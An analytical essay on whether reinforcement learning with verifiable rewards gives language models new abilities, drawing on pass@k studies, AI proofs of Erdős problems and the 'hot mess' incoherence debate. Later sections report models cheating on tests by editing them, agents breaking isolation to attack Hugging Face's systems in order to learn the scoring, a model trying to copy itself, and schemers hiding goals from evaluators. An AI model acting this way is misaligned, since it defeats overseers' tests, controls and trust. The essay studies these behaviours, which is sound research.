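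Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise a model's accuracy and still reduce the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RLVR, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 99.7% to 50%.

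Researchers can test what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds by giving the pretrained and RLVR-trained versions of a model many attempts at each problem. If RLVR teaches new methods, the trained version should stay ahead however many attempts both get. If it only makes the model use its existing good methods more often, the pretrained version should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

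### Where the pretrained model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with openly available models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other researchers had already trained versions of these with RLVR, which rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave the original and RLVR-trained models the same prompts on six sets of problems, ranging from school exercises to AIME, a hard American competition. They ran similar tests on computer code and on mathematics problems with pictures.

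With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models solved more problems than the pretrained models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models overtook them on every set of mathematics problems. On the Minerva set, the largest pretrained model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. On AIME, an RL-trained model that was nearly 30% ahead with one attempt also lost its lead as the number of attempts grew.

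A model with hundreds of attempts might reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read some of the solutions. Among school-level problems that the pretrained model got right less than 5% of the time, it answered 25 correctly at least once, and 24 of those had at least one sound solution. The RL-trained model also answered 25, and 23 had at least one sound solution. The results followed the same pattern in coding, where guessing hardly helps because a program has to pass every test.

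Yue and colleagues also found that the pretrained model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the RL-trained model could. On two of those problems, the RL-trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the pretrained model, meaning that the pretrained model assigned them high probability and could easily have written them. Two problems are too few to show much, but the finding is consistent with the other results. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

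Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had taught the models to find solutions sooner, not to find new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly reports that the questions models stopped solving outnumbered those they started solving, even as the models' accuracy on a single attempt improved. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues, along with 2025 papers by Karan and Du and by Venhoff and colleagues, to support his view that RLVR plays a limited role.

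Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend what a model could do. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly ahead of its pretrained version, however many attempts each was given. The gain came through imitation, but DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through large-scale RLVR, so the smaller model may have been copying methods that RL found.

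The same problem affects part of the main comparison. One of the coding models started as a distilled copy of DeepSeek-R1, so its "before" version had already learned from an RL-trained model. The models were also fairly small. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that RL makes up a growing share of training, so older papers may not apply for long. Yue and colleagues blamed current RL methods, not RL in general, and suggested that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might give better results.

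### Problems the pretrained model never solved

A model learns little through RLVR from a problem it always gets wrong, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason ordinary RLVR stays within the pretrained model's range. With 8 training attempts at each problem, as in Yue and colleagues' runs, a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem succeeds at least once about 15% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, it does so in only about one in 1,250 sets of 8 attempts. Training therefore improves what the model can nearly do already. The paper proposes a curriculum that moves the model to harder problems as they come within reach.

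RL can still extend a model's abilities. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested whether a model that reads images could find routes through mazes. Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model almost never solved a maze that needed more than two steps, and never one that needed five or more, even with 512 attempts. After RLVR, it could solve mazes of about six steps, and it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns, which it had consistently failed before.

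The original model scored zero on whole groups of mazes, so its chance of solving them must have been much lower than 0.1%. On a single maze, 512 failures would prove little, since a model with a 0.1% chance would fail that often about 60% of the time. A better objection than the limited number of attempts is that pretraining had probably taught the model little about mazes, which made the skill easy for RL to add. *The Invisible Leash* mentions researchers who think that pretrained models catch up only in subjects where they were well trained to begin with.

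*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found gains in mathematics too, where pretraining is strong. Its researchers tracked problems that the pretrained model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the overall pass@256 hid the gains. When the researchers updated the model only on a group of the hardest problems, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the pretrained model's. The choice of training problems therefore seems to explain at least part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw.

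The length of training may also matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RLVR works in two stages. At first it strengthens the choices the model already favours, which narrows its range. Once those have settled, further training can shift probability towards unlikely but promising choices, and the range grows again. The paper cites experiments in which prolonged training had this effect, and others in which RLVR occasionally produced correct solutions that the pretrained model could not reach. If the account is right, researchers who stopped training early and those who continued could both have reported their results correctly.

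However, a model can score higher without gaining a new skill. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) studies one model on two tasks, including activity scheduling, and warns that a gain may come from superficial strategies that exploit the scoring.

RLVR can also make new problems solvable without teaching the model any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 56 million attempts. If RLVR raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts. The pretrained model could already do every step, but it would not have completed the proof in any realistic number of attempts.

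This example shows that the dispute is partly about definitions. One could say that pretraining supplied the whole ability, because it supplied all the steps, or that RL did, because the model could not solve the problem before RL. The evidence supports Yue and colleagues on short RL runs with small models in familiar subjects, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that RL can only bring out abilities the model already has.

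### How much computing power goes into RL

The share of computing power that developers devote to RL is weaker evidence, since a training stage can use a lot of it without adding much to a model's abilities. But in *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes concedes that his rule of thumb about imitation might stop being true if RLVR grows enough, so the scale of RL still matters.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) in small models. When the budget was small, the best split gave nearly all of it to pretraining, because RL needs a decent model to start from. As the budget grew, the best share for RL in a model with 20 million weights rose from 5% to 32%. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical paper, also gives pretraining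 the largest share, but it predicts that the best share for RL eventually falls again as the budget keeps growing. Leading models are many thousands of times larger than 20 million weights, so neither result establishes how their developers should divide their compute.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. The larger model's score on a coding test rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. For the larger model, generating attempts took 43.8% of the RL cost, updating the weights took 43.5%, and grading took the rest. The first two costs were about equal, whereas Byrnes had thought that RLVR uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates. These sums cover only RL, so they don't show RL's share of the total cost.

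The highest figure for RL is second-hand. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on a marketing blog, says that the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed using more computing power for RL on its model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the underlying model. The post adds that this is now true of leading laboratories in general, which doesn't follow from one specialised model.

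Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, most of the improvement between them must have come from later stages of training or from letting the models think for longer. But Kourabi and Patel are outside analysts, and we can't infer from their claim how much the later stages cost.

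The answer also depends on whether one measures RL's share of training by calculations or by cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because generating attempts uses them less efficiently. If RL makes up 20% of the calculations, and chips run at 12.5% of top speed in RL and 25% in pretraining, RL takes a third of the chip time and so about a third of the money.

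Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says the data on scaling RL is limited, but also that RL lets models do things they couldn't do before, however long they were given to think. An outsider could defend an RL share of a few per cent or of more than half for a closed model in 2026.

### Search with an automatic check

Models can also go beyond human data when a program checks their work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve do this in different ways. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton give as an example of learning from experience, uses the checker to train its network. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and RL makes it more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to accepted proofs.

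In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes, much as in natural selection. The search doesn't need to change the models' weights.

Selection of this kind can add up quickly. Suppose a system makes 1,024 variants in each of 20 rounds, or 20,480 in total, and keeps the best one from each round. The chance that 20 unselected changes would all be that good is 1 in 2²⁰⁰, so selection contributes up to 200 bits. Choosing the best of 20,480 programs written from scratch would contribute only about 14 bits. The advantage depends on whether small improvements can build on each other, which they often can in programs but may not in a proof that needs one surprising idea.

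Systems like AlphaEvolve owe their results to both imitation and optimisation. Pretraining makes the proposed changes sensible, and the search finds the rare ones that work.

### The Erdős problems

AI systems began to solve some of the hundreds of problems that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved, but it was hard to tell what this meant. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 that the mathematician Terence Tao thought only 1–2% of the open problems were simple enough for AI to solve with little human help. He also warned that many of the problems had never received serious attention and that people rarely report failed attempts.

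*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a more careful test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked alone and without internet access, but had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. They had to write a proof or disproof that Lean accepted.

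A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. The other four models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. One of Astra's results concerns the sums of all pairs of numbers in a set of n whole numbers, and how many different primes must divide at least one of those sums. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this number grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős wanted a stronger bound. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that raises the guaranteed number of primes from about 14 to 1,000.

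Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, which brought the total to five:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 (sets whose subsets all have different sums) | 2 of 4 |
| 74 (graphs that are almost two-colourable) | 6 of 6 |
| 126 (primes dividing sums of pairs) | 4 of 4 |
| 548 (trees inside graphs with many edges) | 1 of 3 |
| 571 (how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern) | 1 of 3 |

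Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost over $220,000, while the official run cost roughly $20,000. As with pass@k, extra attempts helped most on problems the model could solve some of the time.

More solutions soon followed. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of proofs from OpenAI. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that an internal model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and produced 722 manuscripts, three of which OpenAI later withdrew. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average.

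In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published what he said was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement and credited Claude with the crucial steps. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* adds that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the Lean code, though mathematicians still had to examine it further. This is a far greater result than the Erdős proofs, but it shows less about what a model can do alone, because an expert chose the approach.

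### Imitation going further, or optimisation taking over?

Astra can't have copied its proofs, because nobody had published any. It also doesn't seem to have had one stored answer for each problem, since Adamczewski and Bloom, on a first inspection, counted three distinct arguments among its four proofs for problem 126. So current systems can produce important results that human data don't contain.

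The results can still owe a great deal to imitation. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts may need time to work out which parts are new. Astra's short proof for problem 548 counts the same collection of objects in two ways, a technique that would appear many times in any model's pretraining data. If RLVR had made each familiar step more reliable, as in the example of the 50-step proof, Astra could have solved an open problem using only methods already found in human mathematics.

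On the other hand, the test depended on optimisation throughout. Astra worked for hours and could keep revising until Lean accepted a proof, which is search with an automatic check. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same tools and a similar budget, and failed on the two problems that Astra solved in all ten of its attempts. Much of the difference must therefore have come from Astra itself. Without knowing how OpenAI trained it, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was better pretraining or more RL.

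Older models sometimes have abilities that nobody has tried to use. thezvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved one of them. This suggests that asking the right question can matter as much as having a newer model. But it isn't evidence for pretraining over RL, because the older models had been through both.

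The most likely explanation is that pretraining supplied most of the ideas and techniques, while RL and the checker made it possible to combine them over much longer chains of reasoning. That is more than Byrnes's description of current models allows for, but well short of the civilisation in a sealed box that he uses as his standard.

### Measurements that would separate the two readings

The most direct test would be to give the pretrained version of Astra the same 68 conjectures, tools and checker, but many more attempts. If it solved problem 126 once in a few hundred attempts, RL would mainly have saved time, whereas if it failed after a million, RL would have added something that matters in practice. The pretrained model may not know how to use the tools, so it would need a few examples of their use, but not enough to teach it mathematics.

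A second test would keep the pretraining the same and vary the amount of RL. Researchers would take the problems the pretrained model had never solved, retest it on them to rule out bad luck, and see how many became solvable as RL increased. If the number soon levelled off, pretraining would be limiting what the model could learn to solve. If it kept rising long after the model had mastered the problems it could sometimes solve before RL, optimisation would account for more of the model's ability.

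Neither test could distinguish steps that RL had introduced from existing ones it had made more reliable. To tell them apart, researchers could take a finished proof and ask the pretrained model to continue it from many points. If the model usually suggested the correct next step, or an equivalent one, RL would have sharpened existing skills. If the proof depended on a step that the model practically never suggested, even when given everything before it, that step would be a good candidate for something RL had discovered. The probability of the whole text would be much less useful, because it is tiny for any long text. Even if a model assigns each fragment a 70% probability, the probability of 3,000 fragments in a row is about 1 in 10⁴⁶⁵.

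Running any of the three tests on a closed model requires its pretrained version, which the company keeps private. The company would have to run the tests itself or let outsiders do so.

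## Whether more capable models behave more like consistent optimisers

The third point of dispute is whether models act more like consistent optimisers as they become more capable. Outsiders can't examine the pretrained versions of the leading models, but they can observe how the finished models behave. If intelligence is optimisation, more capable models should act more like consistent optimisers, and their failures should tend to come from competently pursuing the wrong goal. If understanding and goal pursuit are separate, a very capable model could still make mistakes that serve no goal.

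Suppose an AI orders drugs for a hospital. It might order too much of the same drug every week because it is pursuing a target its designers did not intend, or too much of a different drug each week, with no pattern. Both cases waste money, but only in the first does the AI look like an optimiser and have a reason to resist correction.

### The hot-mess conjecture

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that the second kind of failure becomes more typical as systems get smarter. The usual argument for AI catastrophe assumes that a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution. He doubted this because people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they hold conflicting goals, change them and sabotage their own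 plans.

To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. He explained coherence in several ways, including how well a single fixed utility function accounts for what an entity does, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". No one did both rankings, and he did not tell the judges his hypothesis.

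Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the judges rated the smarter entities as less coherent. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and described its results as suggestive rather than definitive.

The judges may have been ranking simplicity rather than coherence. A thermostat seems coherent because one short sentence describes everything it does. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions. His wording also conflated having a single fixed goal with not undermining one's own goals. Someone who raises children, runs a business and plays the cello doesn't have a single fixed goal, but may not be undermining any of the three. One reader noticed that the choice of organisations could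 have produced the pattern by itself. If institutions become famous by being either clever or well run, a famous one that is badly run is probably clever.

Readers also objected that a system doesn't have to be very coherent to be dangerous. People are less coherent than amoebas, yet they kill huge numbers of them when they clean a sink. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection. He suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8. A system with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30, so it is less coherent but more powerful. The survey can't show whether total capability or the fraction applied coherently changes faster.

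### Repeated errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the judges' opinions with a measurement. The group, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

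For example, two models each write the same program many times, and every version goes through ten tests. Both models fail one test in ten on average. The first fails the same test every time, while the second fails each test in a tenth of its runs.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails each test in 10% of runs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

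If there were 100 tests and the second model failed each one in 1% of runs, its error-incoherence would be 0.99. When each test is simply passed or failed, error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh run would pass a test that an earlier run failed. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version that compares probabilities, and they found similar patterns with two other versions.

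In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were then current. The tasks included GPQA, a set of hard science questions; MMLU, which covers general knowledge; and SWE-bench, which involves repairing real software. The researchers also asked the models questions such as whether they would resist being modified. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they let the leading models spread their probability over several answers, so that the models could express uncertainty instead of guessing.

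### Results by length, difficulty and size

The models' errors were more scattered when they reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much the models wrote before answering, and software repair tasks by how many actions the models took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and every type of task. It rose in almost the same way for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones got more answers right.

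Harder questions take longer to answer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the model's median length for that question. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer ones were substantially more scattered.

When the researchers instead raised the limit on reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly, except in Sonnet 4. They suggest that models allowed to think for longer may catch more of their own mistakes. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

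Averaging several attempts helped more. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. If a model's bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, averaging nine attempts cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. This is easy to do with exam questions, but not with an agent's actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

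The results by size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size on the hard questions, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

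### Small models trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue that objective reliably. They used a mathematical function shaped like a valley in four dimensions, with sides that curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. A simple program took 20,000 walks downhill from random starting points, each made up of 4,096 steps of fixed length. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to read a position as a string of digits and write out the next step.

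Each trained network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The larger networks finished closer to the bottom. As network size increased, the average finishing point approached the target much faster than the scatter around it shrank, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that these networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to follow it through a long sequence of steps.

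This was the study's most direct test of a model acting as an optimiser, but the networks were trained towards only one target, the bottom of the valley. A learned optimiser may end up with the wrong objective if several objectives would have earned the same score in training. The experiment couldn't test for this, because the networks learned to copy correct steps towards a single target. It is better evidence about how small errors build up over a long task, which matters for any agent, whatever its goal.

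### Is this what people mean by incoherence?

RobertM, a LessWrong user, criticised the study in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objected mainly that its technical measure of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent, but a nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, because almost all of its tiny error comes from variance. He asked why a high incoherence score should reassure anyone that the second model would not pursue goals against human interests.

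Another commenter pointed out that acting randomly can also be a good strategy. A perfect rock, paper, scissors player chooses among the three moves at random, each with equal probability. Their moves vary because they are pursuing a goal well.

RobertM also thought the abstract was misleading about how the results changed with model size. He noted that in Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell as size increased in four of the five groups of questions, and rose only slightly in the hardest. In his view, the smaller networks in the valley experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias did not show how a capable model with a wrong goal would behave.

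The study's team wrote two replies. In the first, one of the authors agreed with some of the criticism and said that calling the quantity "coherence" had caused much of the confusion. The author said "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a better name, because the study had not examined how few errors models make or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

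In the longer reply, the author defended the research but apologised for a hastily written blog post. The author argued that companies try to reduce their models' total error but do little to control whether the remaining error is bias or variance, so it is worth measuring how that balance changes. The author also argued that a measured trend is a better guide to future systems than a thought experiment, and that two of the three comparisons by size clearly linked greater intelligence to more incoherent errors. But those two were the opinion survey and the valley experiment. The third, which used real language models, gave the mixed result.

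They also disagreed about deception. The author argued that the framework covers a scheming model, because such a model would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want, which would show up as bias. In a separate exchange with a commenter who defended the study, RobertM wrote that a schemer would look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it. RobertM is right on this point, because a model hiding a goal would answer the test questions as well as it could, so its remaining errors would be ordinary mistakes, which might well be scattered.

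The study still has some bearing on the question. The commenter who defended it pointed out that a model with strong general abilities and a wrong goal should usually fail consistently, because it would know what served that goal and do it. For example, an agent that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin would run to the right every time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a model does not combine strong general abilities with a wrong goal. The same commenter thought a well-calibrated summary would call the evidence "extremely weak" when applied to much more capable AI, which seems fair.

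### Do the experiments support the conclusion?

A second critic on LessWrong challenged the comparison between long and short attempts at the same question. The critic argued that on many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whoever was answering. If so, the result reflects a property of the questions and is weak evidence about the models.

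Hägele and colleagues did not rule this out, and they say they did not investigate what causes the scatter. The objection weakens any inference from the scatter about what the models are like inside. It affects their practical prediction less, because even if long tasks simply offer more ways to go wrong, agents that work on them will still fail in more varied ways.

Harder tasks do not necessarily raise error-incoherence, at least for the software repairs. If a task is so hard that the model fails the same test every time, the failure counts as consistent and lowers the measure. The measure rises only if the model fails tests that it could have passed on another run. The result was therefore not obvious for these repairs, although others thought it too obvious to be worth reporting because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks.

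The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, here meaning that each word it writes changes the state from which it writes the next. Systems that optimise a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems. RobertM replied, with the help of an answer from Claude, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training finds those without trouble. The longer reply accepted the comparison and said that nearly every useful property takes work to train. That is reasonable, but it leaves open which properties take the most work, and companies are working very hard on agents that can finish long tasks.

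### Consistent preferences

Other research has found models to be surprisingly consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two situations they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". The 500 situations included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Since 500 situations make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked only about the most informative ones. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders.

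They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Because the answers varied, they gave each situation an average utility and a spread around it, and calculated how often a model with those utilities would prefer one situation to another:

chance of preferring x to y = Φ((average of x − average of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the average utility is 1 for the parrot and 0 for the other situation, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts the answers well across hundreds of pairs, the model's preferences are consistent.

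Larger models had firmer preferences, and the utilities fitted their answers better. These models also had fewer circular preferences, which would expose an agent to a money pump. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three situations would form a circle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that these could lead to goal-directed behaviour.

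The low rate of circular preferences is impressive, but part of the consistency comes from the method. A model that always answers "A", whatever the order of the options, contradicts itself, but it appears indifferent between the two situations once the researchers average over both orders. Forcing a choice also produces a preference where a model might otherwise have said it had none.

A larger problem is that ranking situations is different from acting to bring them about. A travel agent can consistently rank 500 holidays for a client without wanting to go on any of them. A pretrained model's training data includes a great deal about what people like, so the model could give consistent answers by imitating a person with settled tastes. Mazeika and colleagues reject the idea that models merely repeat opinions from their training, but consistency alone can't show whether they are right, because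 a good imitation of a consistent person would also be consistent.

Their findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Their study asked for a single letter and examined all the answers, whereas Hägele and colleagues examined only errors, which varied most in long chains of reasoning and action. A model could consistently rank one outcome above another and still make erratic mistakes over 200 steps towards either of them.

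*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more directly whether RL adds goals. It compared models trained with RL to reason, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained with RL from human feedback, on tasks that gave them opportunities to pursue instrumental goals. In one case, a model asked to make money began trying to copy itself. This is what one would expect if RL strengthens the pursuit of outcomes. But the models differed in more than their RL, and behaviour in a written scenario may not carry over to real work.

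### Cheating for a score

Hägele and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where they thought the official score matched what people wanted. They point out that bias can arise because a model misses the objective it was trained on, or because that objective differs from what its designers intended. They expect the first kind of bias to shrink as models improve, along with variance, and worry that the second would then make up most of the error. They therefore count reward hacking among the problems that their results make relatively more important.

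By 2026, reward hacking had become common enough to interfere with measurements of what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when cheating did not count as success and more than 270 hours when it did.

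Neither number reliably measures the model's ability, and METR had already warned that its tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours. The difference between the two numbers is more informative, because cheating could change the estimate this much only if it accounted for a considerable share of the model's apparent successes on long tasks.

Cheating doesn't prove that a model's goal is a high score. RL may have reinforced a habit, such as editing any test that fails, which the model may apply without considering the score. If the scoring changed so that this no longer worked, a model acting from habit would keep editing tests, whereas a model pursuing the score would try to find out how the new scoring worked.

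An incident in July 2026 looked more like the pursuit of a score. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published a report in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be kept apart during the test, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to learn how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers mattered less.

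If METR is right, the agents went far outside the task to get information that was useful mainly because it could help them score well, rather than just repeating a trick that had worked in training. Judging an agent's motive means interpreting its actions and written reasoning, though, and that reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced the agent. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so their instructions already pointed them towards breaking into things. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about how far agents will go for a score than about what they would do without being asked to attack anything.

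### Scattered across runs, single-minded within one

The hot-mess results and the cheating concern different kinds of consistency, so they need not conflict. Error-incoherence compares separate runs of the same task. An agent pursues a score within a single run, when it tries one approach, sees that it has failed and tries another to reach the same goal.

Suppose an agent attempts a programming task 100 times. In 80 runs it does the work honestly. In the other 20 it gets stuck and spends hours looking for a way to fool the tests, and it finds a different way each time. If researchers count cheating as the error, the error is 0.2, the bias² is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.8. By this measure, the agent's failures are mostly due to variance, even though it pursued the score persistently in each of the 20 bad runs.

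The result also depends on what the researchers count as correct. If they use the official test score, all 100 runs succeed and there is no error to divide. A study that marks answers with automatic tests can't detect a model that has learned to pass those tests by cheating, so it may miss the failures that look most like optimisation.

Small differences early in a run could determine what kind of run it becomes. A model chooses its words partly at random, and one early choice may lead it to treat a failing test as a sign of a fault in its own code or as an obstacle to remove. Later steps build on that choice, so the model's behaviour can be unpredictable before a run but quite predictable once the run is under way. This would also fit with the internal plans researchers have found in some networks, since a network can have a plan for one game or line of verse without having the same plan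 the next time.

To test for this, researchers could interrupt a run, block the method the agent is using, restart it many times from that point, and count how often it finds another route to the same result. An agent that had stumbled into cheating would usually give up or do something unrelated, while one that was pursuing the score would keep finding other ways to get it. The first reply to RobertM lists a similar property, whether the errors within one attempt are related, among the kinds of coherence that the study did not measure.

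Consistency between runs matters more when many agents work at once. If each of 1,000 agents has a 2% chance of pursuing something harmful, and they act independently, about 20 will do so, probably in different ways and without helping each other. Averaging or voting would then remove most of the damage, as it did with o4-mini's exam answers. But if the agents can communicate, hundreds can adopt one agent's idea. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, so nobody could treat their errors as independent.

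## How the route changes the risks of design choices

How developers should respond to a model that cheats depends on whether it cheats from habit or to get a high score. Better training examples can replace a bad habit, but they may not stop a model that pursues the score. Other design choices depend on the same distinction, including how long a model may search, how long a period its rewards cover and how much RL it goes through.

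### The objective or the data

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that a direct optimiser is only as safe as its objective, because developers can control nothing else. With an amortised optimiser, they can also choose the data, and he expects the optimiser's behaviour in new situations to stay fairly close to its past behaviour.

More computing power makes a direct optimiser with a flawed objective more dangerous, because the optimiser finds worse actions the further it searches. More computing power may make an amortised optimiser safer. If 1 in 10,000 of the solved cases it learns from is dangerous, more training should bring its rate of dangerous answers closer to that figure. The main risk is then that it generalises badly and gives dangerous behaviour more probability than the data justify.

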